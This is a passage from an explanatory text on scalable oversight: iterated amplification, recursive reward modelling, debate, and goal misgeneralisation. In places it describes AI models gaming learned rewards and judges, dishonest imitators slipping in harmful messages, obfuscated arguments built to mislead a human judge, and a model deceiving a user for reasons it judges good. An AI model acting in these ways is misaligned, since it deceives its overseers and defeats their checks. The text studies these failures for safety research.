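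The experiment shows that a model can learn to answer hard questions when nobody supplies the answers, but it leaves the more important assumptions untested. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether people can divide interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn their messier ways of doing so. The experiment also does not test whether a model can pick up a person's values in this way, because the puzzles involve no value judgements. Each has one correct answer, which the rules for dividing it fully determine.

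Training must also cover every subquestion that can arise. Suppose the model trains on questions about whole networks, and the person asks whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If training never includes questions about log lines, the model's answer will be a guess. That guess then affects the person's final answer, which the model is trained to reproduce. For the puzzles, the researchers chose the training questions so that every subquestion was reasonably likely to appear among them. In a realistic setting, the designer would have to predict what people will ask.

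### A tree of people consulting people

If each round of training copies its target perfectly, the model answers after the first round as the person would alone. After the second, it answers as the person would with copies of themselves to consult, and after the third, those copies can consult copies of their own. The limit of this process is *HCH*, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". If each question is divided into three subquestions, a tree with ten levels below the top contains 88,573 consultations, each small enough for one person.

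HCH is the target of training, but a real model can fall short of it. A large enough tree could play perfect chess if its members examined every possible continuation. A model that has to answer in one go can't do that, so it can match the tree only where a quicker method exists. A real system also learns from the predictor instead of the person. The predictor has to guess what the person would do in unfamiliar situations, as do the imitators that Cohen and colleagues analysed for the KL penalty.

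Researchers disagree about whether even a perfect HCH would be safe. Supporters argue that every part of the tree is an ordinary person following careful instructions, so people can reason about what it would do. Critics answer that human societies are also made of ordinary people, yet societies often do things that no sensible individual would choose. A misleading argument or threat that corrupts one person in the tree could also spread if that person passes it on in an answer.

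Stricter instructions reduce these risks, but they also reduce what the tree can do. For example, a tree whose members may answer only arithmetic questions is safe but nearly useless. The dispute is about whether HCH can be safe and still do the work people want from it.

### Imitating the answer or maximising approval

The fourth process trains the model to imitate the answer that a person reaches with help. A designer could instead show the model's own answer to the person, let them consult copies of the model, and train the model to get the highest possible rating. Suppose these are the possible answers to the network question:

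| Answer | Chance that the person would write it | Person's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second login check | 70% | 8 |
| Replace the old router | 30% | 7 |
| An impressive long plan with a flaw that the person can't spot | 0% | 9 |

A model that imitates perfectly gives the first answer 70% of the time, gives the second 30% of the time, and never gives the third. A model that maximises approval always gives the third. Imitation therefore removes the incentive to game the person's judgement, just as behavioural cloning removed the incentive behind the parcel loop.

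Maximising approval can also spoil the help the person relies on. The copies that answer the person's subquestions were trained the same way, so they too give whatever answers people rate most highly. The ideal limit then becomes a tree in which people alternate with models that maximise their approval, rather than a tree of people alone.

One proposed fix is for the person to write their own answer first, then rate the model's answer by how close it is to theirs. With perfect ratings, this would amount to imitation. But the person still has to read the model's answer, which could change their mind about what counts as close.

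Approval has one large advantage over imitation. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, even with help, and imitation alone doesn't train a model to produce such an answer. The safety of imitation also depends on how people use their copies. If a person handles a hard question by having the copies search through millions of possible answers for the one they would like best, the model learns to imitate an answer chosen for approval. Some researchers therefore favour using approval only where imitation is not good enough.

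Christiano and colleagues used imitation for the puzzles, but they suspect that in many important applications the model will need to maximise a reward function learned from the judgements of a person who has help.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, developed this version. In *recursive reward modelling*, the helpers assist with evaluation and do not answer parts of the question itself. It works in stages:

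1. A first system trains on a reward model fitted to people's judgements, on a task that they can evaluate unaided.
2. The first system helps people judge a second system's work on a harder task, and the second system trains on a reward model fitted to those judgements.
3. The second system helps with the evaluation of a third, and so on.

Suppose a designer wants a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgement would take too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so people can train the helpers. As with a rubric, the helpers' jobs together have to cover everything that matters.

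The method assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, which is plausible for many tasks. For example, it can take a very long time to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Leike and colleagues note that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because judging whether "yes" is correct takes as much work as answering. They expect the assumption to hold if the system also has to explain its answer, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to find.

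Because the system maximises a learned reward, it can exploit flaws in that reward. Leike and colleagues reprint an Atari result in which researchers fitted a reward model, froze it, and trained a new agent on it. The agent's learned reward rose while its true game score fell sharply. They mainly suggest collecting judgements throughout training, so that people can correct the reward model when the agent finds a loophole.

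But this relies on people noticing the loophole, and at each stage the helpers take over more of the evaluation. If the helper that summarises plots has learned to write summaries that people like, accurate or not, the novelist may get a high reward for an incoherent plot. Leike and colleagues leave open whether such mistakes grow from one stage to the next, or whether several helpers checking one another could keep them small.

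### Judging an argument one step at a time

Both methods depend on *factored cognition*, the idea that people can do difficult thinking in small pieces, each done by someone who does not see the whole. The research organisation Ought (2018) describes two web applications for testing this with human participants. In Mosaic, participants answered questions by posing subquestions, while Relay left the structure open to see how people would divide the work. By the time of *What we do and why* (2019), Ought had moved from dividing tasks to dividing their evaluation, which is closer to recursive reward modelling.

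Ought (2020) then measured how well people could evaluate arguments in pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations from the review. A second expert picked quotations to rebut the argument. Each judge saw only one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step did.

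| What the judges were given | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with smaller claims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so the divided arguments helped. They were good at keeping out false claims, which Ought cared about most, but more than half of the true claims were rejected too.

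The figures probably overstate how well the method works. Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and used a different rule for each row. Three other rules gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55% for the longest arguments. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought's results do not show whether the extra layer of smaller claims made a real difference.

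Under one of the less favourable rules, nine false claims passed, and in eight cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims showed that the reviewer was excited about the film spreading, but for its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and so could not point out what was missing.

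Some of these problems come from the set-up, and Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words and simplifying each step. The arguments averaged about four steps, which is tiny compared with HCH. The results are weak evidence against factored cognition in general, but they show that people can find even a small, isolated step hard to judge.

### Summaries of whole novels

The largest test with a language model came from Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The procedure was:

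1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages, and the model summarises each.
2. The program joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group. This leaves about 20 longer summaries.
3. The model summarises groups of those, and repeats this until there is one summary of the whole book, usually after three rounds of combining.

When summarising a passage, the model also received summaries of the preceding text. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written summaries, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty.

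People judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which might itself consist of summaries, so they could give feedback on a whole book without reading it. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same data without dividing the books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. As in MONA, no reward passed from a later summary back to an earlier one.

Two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had never seen, then wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), a 6 is about the average for a summary written by a person. On average, the model did significantly worse than people. Its summaries often read like lists of events, and some contained errors caused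 by missing context. For example, when a character in *Pride and Prejudice* is asked for her hand for a dance, the model reported a marriage proposal.

Training on more of the tree did not help as expected. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well on whole books as models trained at every level. This is encouraging in one way, because the skill carried over to levels where people had given no feedback. But the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible reason is distribution shift. Each round of training changes the summaries the model writes at the lower levels, so at the higher levels it always works from text unlike the text it trained on.

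The project tested less of iterated amplification than its scale suggests. A fixed program divided the books, so nobody had to work out how to split the task. The researchers also did not train a single model to summarize a whole book directly, which would have corresponded to the fourth process. People already know what a good summary is and can judge one directly at every level, so the goal was not implicit in how they combined the parts. Many newer models can process an entire novel at once, so they no longer need the book to be divided, but a person who wants to check the summary without reading the book still needs help.

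When the project's system put the parts together, people rated the resulting summaries of whole books significantly lower than the summaries at any single level.

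## Whether good answers to the parts give a good answer to the whole

The book summariser lost quality when it put its own summaries together. Iterated amplification also builds each answer out of earlier ones, round after round, so its safety depends on what happens to answers when people combine them and models copy the result. The usual argument for it is an induction with three premises:

1. The person is trustworthy, meaning that they don't try to mislead or harm whoever asks the question.
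2. If the current model is trustworthy, a person who consults copies of it is also trustworthy, and can answer harder questions.
3. If the person with these copies is trustworthy, a model trained on their answers is trustworthy.

The first useful model learns from the person working alone, so it is trustworthy. The person can therefore safely consult it when answering questions, and the next model learns from those answers. The same argument applies to any number of rounds. But a failure in one round can spoil every later round, because each model helps produce the answers that the next one learns from.

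### How errors add up

Trustworthy people still make mistakes, and a tree of questions can easily contain 1,000 subquestions. If the final answer is right only when every subanswer is right, and each subanswer is independently right with probability 0.99, then the final answer is right with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004.

Voting helps a great deal if the errors are independent. If three copies answer each subquestion and the majority decides, a subanswer is wrong with probability

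3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

and all 1,000 are right with probability 0.74. But voting doesn't correct an error that all three copies make. Suppose a tenth of the errors are shared, perhaps because the person who trained the model had a mistaken idea about passwords. The probability then falls to 0.29, and no number of extra copies can raise it above 0.999^1000, or 0.37. Copies of one model have the same parameters and learned from the same answers, so they probably share many of their errors.

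Whether the final answer is right also depends heavily on how the person combines the parts. If they go with the majority of 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, and each piece is right 99% of the time, the final answer is almost certain to be right.

### Good parts and a bad whole

Even if every subanswer is accurate and every copy means well, the result could be harmful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued this in a 2018 critique of Christiano's approach, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky compares the tree of consultations to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules that let the room hold a conversation in Chinese. The person can't influence what the room says. Similarly, the copies could together plan a break-in even though each does a harmless job. One could list who has access to a company's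 servers, another could draft an email in the director's style, and a third could work out when the office is empty.

Yudkowsky doubts that such a system could do advanced work in any other way. He imagines people who start the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and then stop work. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that is hard to explain to anyone who doesn't know calculus. If they succeeded only by carrying out steps of a computation that none of them understood, their good intentions would not influence what the computation did.

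Christiano agrees that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, and says his argument never relied on such a guarantee. He thinks a system behaves badly because something in it optimises for bad results, so he wants to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them into a more capable system without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. On this view, the three copies won't produce a plan for a break-in unless something in the system selects for one.

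This reply replaces the second premise with a narrower one, that people can gain enough ability by dividing work without adding harmful optimisation. The Chinese room neither refutes nor supports the narrower premise. If the copies searched for the highest-scoring answer, they would gain ability, but the search would also bring back the pressure that imitation was supposed to remove. Christiano concedes that well-meaning agents can together carry out harmful optimisation. He thinks the disagreement is about whether people can divide difficult thinking at all, and proposed to settle it by finding simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

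Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how far repetition can take a system. Yudkowsky describes a network whose Go moves improve a little when it runs for longer. A second network could learn to reproduce the first one's state after 100 steps, then run for another 200, and so on. If the original stops improving, so does the whole chain, because it has no record of who won to learn from. Christiano accepts that amplification can do no better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He expects even people who each have little time to reach good enough answers eventually. Yudkowsky isn't sure that a system of people of below-average intelligence, each living for a day, would ever invent the wheel.

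### A person who would lie for a good reason

Most people would deceive someone in some circumstances. Suppose a company asks which router to replace, and the subanswers reveal that the company is using the network to find dissidents. A decent person might name the wrong router on purpose, and a faithful model of that person would do the same. If "trustworthy" means answering the question the user asked, the first premise can therefore fail because the person has good values.

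The reason to trust the model was that it does what the person would do. A designer who wants a more obedient assistant, one that sticks to its task even where the person would refuse, needs a separate reason to trust it. Blocking answers that stray from the task doesn't provide that reason, because the model would still be imitating someone who wants to get a message past the block.

People's conduct in ordinary life is also limited evidence. Someone who wouldn't manipulate a colleague might act differently if they had thousands of copies of themselves and knowledge that nobody else has. In practice, the "person" would probably be a group of researchers with rules and outside advisers. This might make rash decisions less likely, but it would not remove the problem.

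### When the imitation is not exact

Yudkowsky was interested in Christiano's approach because of the third premise. A designer who asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's cube can easily test whether the program solves the cube. It is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send signals to a mobile phone. If the AI exactly imitates a person who wouldn't hide anything in the program, it won't hide anything either.

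However, an imitation that is only good enough to fool an observer guarantees nothing about what the observer can't detect. Exact imitation may also require a dangerously capable system. Yudkowsky points out that beating a particular Go master is easier than playing so much like him that a scholar can't tell the difference. The designer would then need to trust a very powerful learner before the method had produced anything trustworthy.

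He also estimated how hard it would be to catch a dishonest imitator by comparing it with the person. Suppose the imitator predicts the person perfectly, except that it replaces one message in a million with a harmful one. This lowers the probability it gives to every honest message by one part in a million, so each message the real person writes multiplies the odds in the imitator's favour by 0.999999. Those odds fall by a factor of 2.7 after a million messages and by a factor of 1,000 after about seven million. If the system meanwhile passes a billion messages where a harmful one could do damage, the imitator will have delivered about 1,000 harmful messages.

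Christiano thought that cleverer mathematics could reduce the number of samples to a small constant for each bad imitator, but he did not give a method. He agreed that exact imitation is implausible and said that his approach didn't rely on it. He wanted to train imitators that make many mistakes but do no harmful optimisation, using two other techniques. In the first, a more capable overseer inspects how the model reached its answer, to detect hidden side effects. The second is a search for situations in which the model would behave especially badly. The third premise therefore depends on techniques that Christiano considered hard open problems when he defended it. He wrote that a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that he was doomed.

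### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2018, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei proposed a related method called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One breaks its case into smaller claims, the other attacks one of them, and they continue until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to settle. The judge follows only one path through the tree of claims, so the method depends on the attacker knowing which claim is false.

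In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report tests of this method in which human debaters argued about physics problems before judges who knew less physics than they did. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is wrong, so some step must be wrong, but neither can tell which.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false. Identifying a false claim each time the dishonest debater splits a range in two would amount to factoring the number.

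There is also a general recipe. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F:

1. Pick a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can check.
2. Argue for "A" and for "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is wrong, and if A is true, the second is.
3. Support each of these two claims with two more in the same way, using new statements.

This gives four claims after two rounds and 1,024 after ten, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks 50 of the 1,024 at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one.

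The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same. An expert may know an answer from years of similar problems, but has to spell it out in many small steps for someone without that experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty for machines, whose short computations can be too long to write out in a form human judges can follow. The dishonest debater then says that the honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge hears one side call it sound and the other call it flawed, and almost every step they check looks fine. In the honest physics arguments, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to reach the right verdict, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable.

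Iterated amplification has an equivalent problem when the person asks subquestions that the model can only guess at. Those guesses can lead to a wrong answer, and the tree of questions behind it can look just like the tree behind a right answer unless someone checks all of it.

Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics problems they were studying. But they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so it is unclear how often those experts would find them. The problem doesn't arise when an argument is short enough to check completely, or when its conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong.

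### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

An honest debater who can't find the false step can still say how likely each step is to be false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, base a new set of rules on this:

1. A *prover* answers a question, and an *estimator* states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and then divides the question into a few subclaims.
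3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the original question. The prover gains if it differs from the old one in the predicted direction, and loses if it differs in the other.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues on that subclaim with more reward at stake.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probability.

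Suppose the prover falsely claims that a network is secure and supports this with ten subclaims, one of which is false, though neither side knows which. The estimator gives a probability of 0.1 to each of the ten combinations with exactly one false subclaim. Each subclaim is then 90% likely to be true, but the chance that all ten are true is 0, consistent with an initial estimate that the network is not secure. Now suppose the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, and a person then judges the subclaim. The prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so the obfuscation gains it nothing on average.

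An honest prover can still beat a dishonest estimator. If the estimator gives a true claim a low probability, it must either contradict itself in a later round or contradict the human judgement at the end. The rewards grow each round, so the prover's gain from that contradiction outweighs its earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under three main assumptions, the prover answers almost all questions correctly if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim it uses. The estimator must be able to use the same abilities as the prover, as it could if both were copies of one model. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that if each subanswer changes with probability at most ε, the overall answer changes with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ.

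A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold is not stable in this sense. Its ρ is 1,000, so an estimator can reject the whole chain while doubting each step by only 0.1%. The rules reject unstable arguments, even true ones. This keeps out false arguments but does not solve the original problem of telling an honest unstable argument from an obfuscated one.

The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, not that training would find one in practice. It describes a procedure that would find one, but nobody can run it because it needs the true answers. The limit on the estimator's size contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

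Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found simpler rules for the same class of problems. The second debater either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the first debater loses, or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the form of the argument. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and the first debater says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must have the wrong label, so a random pick from the supposed supporters exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time. If the debate goes down d levels, the chance of ending at a false claim is at least 1 in ρ^d. For five levels, this gives:

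| What has to be true at each level | ρ | Debates needed on average to expose a lie, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 papers support the claim, and 66 seem to | about 4 | about 1,000 |
| Most of 99 papers support the claim, and 50 seem to | 50 | about 310 million |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 99 | about 9.5 billion |

With these rules, honesty is the best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do substantially better if they use human judgements only as answers to look up, without assumptions about how people reach them. The problem of unstable arguments therefore extends beyond one protocol.

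Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, a debater that wins honestly can still pursue a second aim by choosing which true claims to present.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of prover-estimator debate with language models, but results for debate more generally are encouraging. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, models trained on maths problems with a language model as the judge. When a single model trained on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising while its true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training two models to debate reduced this gaming of the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that a weaker model judged a stronger one's answers on code, logic and maths better when given a debate than when given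 only one side, but only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. Better average accuracy does not show that obfuscated arguments are rare, because how often they appear also depends on whether the debaters learned to build them and whether the questions made them possible.

### Tasks that resist division

Long proofs divide easily into steps, but one bad step invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a program that checks formal proofs for claims of this kind, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This works less well for the many questions that involve both kinds of claim. A safety case for a power station, for example, contains calculations that must all be right as well as judgements about how its operators will behave.

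Skills that come from experience are harder to divide into parts. Someone who has read two languages for years can often tell that a translation sounds wrong without being able to name a rule it breaks. Dividing translation into looking up words and applying grammar would lose much of what they know. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in physics, where experts felt that one approach to a problem would be cleaner than another but couldn't justify this to the judge step by step. They conclude that people also need some way to trust what a model has learned from data, because debate mainly checks step-by-step reasoning.

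Coming up with new ideas may be hard to divide into parts for a similar reason. People rarely know how they came up with an idea, so they can't give someone else the steps. A defender of amplification can answer that trial and error also produces new ideas and divides easily into proposing small changes and comparing the results. But trial and error of this kind is again a search for whatever scores best.

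There is little evidence about which tasks can be divided. In the tests with puzzles and novels, nobody had to work out how to divide the task, and the arguments about film reviews were short. The physics debates are the closest to difficult expert work, but the debaters often failed to find a division that a layperson could safely judge.

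## Goal misgeneralisation when the specification is correct

Even if a designer finds a safe way to divide a task, and all the feedback in training is correct, the trained system can still pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. The blue-shelf robot did this even though its reward function was perfect. It can also happen to systems that learn from demonstrations or scored steps, because any feedback covers only some situations and several goals usually fit that feedback.

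### The criterion

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing what a system could do with what it does. A system is *capable* of a task in some setting if quick tuning, such as a better prompt or a little extra training, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new setting:

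1. the system is capable of the intended task;
2. its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
3. its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The blue-shelf robot meets all three conditions in a storeroom where the label names a grey shelf. It could learn to use the grey shelf after a few more runs, it doesn't use that shelf now, and it takes the parcel straight to the blue one. The definition doesn't require the robot to want anything or to store a goal internally. Emergent misalignment is too diffuse to meet the third condition.

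It can be hard to tell whether the feedback was correct. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be informative whatever the question, because few of its training questions were harmful. However, the people who compared its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one. If so, the feedback was incorrect, and the advice is not an example of goal misgeneralisation.

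### CoinRun

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the monsters and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

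The agent's score understates the failure, because a character running right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own version, the agent's reward hardly changed.

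Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the agent had learned instead. It had two trained parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The researchers then let the character pass through the wall. If the actor had learned to reach the wall, it should have stopped there, but it kept moving right in all 114 cases. Training had therefore given the two parts different wrong goals, and someone who inspected only the critic would have mispredicted the agent's behaviour.

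Varying the coin's position during training largely fixes the problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels helped greatly. In Shah and colleagues' version, placing it anywhere in the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to pursue coins throughout the level.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, collecting keys in a maze was a subgoal. The agent used each key to open a chest, and only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The researchers suggest that it learned this goal partly because it had keys to pursue more often than chests.

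Rewarding subgoals directly may make this mistake more likely. Potential-based shaping doesn't rule it out, because collecting every key was already close to the best policy in the training mazes.

### An agent that followed the wrong partner

Another agent learned the wrong goal despite perfect demonstrations and a correct reward. Its designers trained it to visit coloured spheres in the correct order in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. It gained reward for going to the correct next sphere and lost reward for going to a wrong one. The order changed from run to run, and the agent could find it by trial and error or by watching a partner, a program that visited the spheres in the right order.

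The reward did not depend on following the partner, although a separate training signal taught the agent to predict where the partner was. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through a run, and the agent learned to remember the order and carry on alone.

Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following the partner and losing reward, even though it could observe the losses, and it did far worse than an agent moving at random. An agent with the intended goal might have followed the partner at first, but the penalties would have led it to explore.

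In training, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the partner goes" led to the same behaviour, because the partner was never wrong. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. It lost less reward this way than it would by following a wrong partner, because standing still incurs no penalties.

This case is better evidence than CoinRun that the problem arises by accident, because nobody designed the training to produce it. The agent's designers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to choose whom to copy. Shah and colleagues repeated this suggestion but did not test it.

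### Needless questions

Language models can make the same mistake when learning from examples in a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns. In each example, the computer asks the user for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer. The model's parameters did not change, so it could learn the task only from the prompt.

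The researchers then tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 different prompts for each number of unknowns. With one or three unknowns, the model generally asked the right number of questions. With no unknowns, it asked needless questions. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user had replied.

The ten examples fit both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question before answering". The model followed the second rule, even though the prompt also told it to give the value once all the variables were known, which supports the first. When demonstrations fit more than one rule, a written instruction is not always enough to make the model follow the intended one. An example with no unknowns would have contradicted the second rule.

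### When the goals rarely differ

Adding situations where the rival goals differ may not help if those situations are too rare. Suppose 1% of the delivery robot's training rooms have a label that names a grey shelf. The blue-shelf robot delivers correctly in the other 99%, so its average return is 0.99 per run, compared with 1 for the intended robot. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return may stop at the blue-shelf policy.

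In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. They call a level *distinguishing* if a policy that pursues the proxy as well as possible can lose return there. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop once a policy's return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels is ε or less, at least one policy that is good enough to end training pursues the proxy perfectly in use. The proof does not establish how likely training is to produce such a policy.

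They propose training on *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable return. For policy π in level θ,

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′

where V is the expected return. *Minimax-regret* training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest. In practice, a second program, the *adversary*, keeps choosing levels where the current policy's regret is high, and the policy trains on those.

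For the blue-shelf robot, the adversary would choose only rooms with a grey-shelf label, where the regret is 1, so the robot could no longer make up for its failures there by doing well elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible also comes within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. The designer doesn't need to know what the proxy is or which levels expose it.

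They tested this in three kinds of maze. Ordinary training sampled levels at random and needed the following shares of distinguishing levels:

| Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the top-left corner | about 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | about 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

The 2% share that worked in CoinRun isn't a safe rule for other tasks. In the corner task, every minimax-regret method tested worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The most advanced method, when given the exact best return for each maze, worked in all three tasks at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%.

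A designer can seldom calculate the best possible return exactly. On the chests task, the most advanced method did worse than ordinary training when the researchers estimated the best return from the best run so far in each maze. In mazes with few chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return by luck, so the estimated regret was too low and the adversary passed over the mazes the agent most needed to train on. All the methods also failed when no distinguishing levels existed, unless the adversary could create some by editing other levels.

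The approach also needs a reward that is reliable in the distinguishing levels. A designer who turned to demonstrations because they couldn't write a reward may not have a reliable one. If the reward is wrong in unusual rooms, the adversary could concentrate training on the rooms where the reward is easiest to game.

### Goals that persist from earlier training

Many systems now learn in several stages, such as imitation followed by reinforcement learning, so a wrong goal might come from a much earlier stage. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and 96 learned two in sequence. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often unlike any goal it had learned, and recorded which it reached first. They tested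 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair.

Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score for every object to three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time. Because the scores were fitted to the same agent's other choices, this accuracy is evidence that its preferences were consistent, but not that they could be predicted from its training.

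Agents trained on one object and then another still valued the features of the first, even those that the second didn't share. Shape usually mattered more than colour.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from training history. A simplified version shows how it works. Let an object's value be the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training on an object raises both equally until their sum reaches a target, here 4, and all values start at 0:

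| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red plus only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black plus | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, red already has a value of 2 when the second stage starts, so red and plus split the remaining 2. Red ends up with more value than it would from training on red plus alone, and plus ends up with less. The red cross is then worth 5 and the red plus 4, so the agent prefers its old goal to the one it has just trained on. The real agents showed broadly the same pattern, with shared features gaining value and new ones gaining less.

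The full model lets agents learn some features faster than others and confuse similar ones. Even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages predicted them almost as well, so most of the variation in preferences came from which goals an agent had trained on.

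These experiments used small agents in mazes, with at most two stages, one network design and one training run per agent. We cannot tell from the results how strongly goals persist in a language model. But they are a reason to check that the blue-shelf robot no longer favours blue after a designer corrects it with new training rooms.

### What demonstrations and step scores can add

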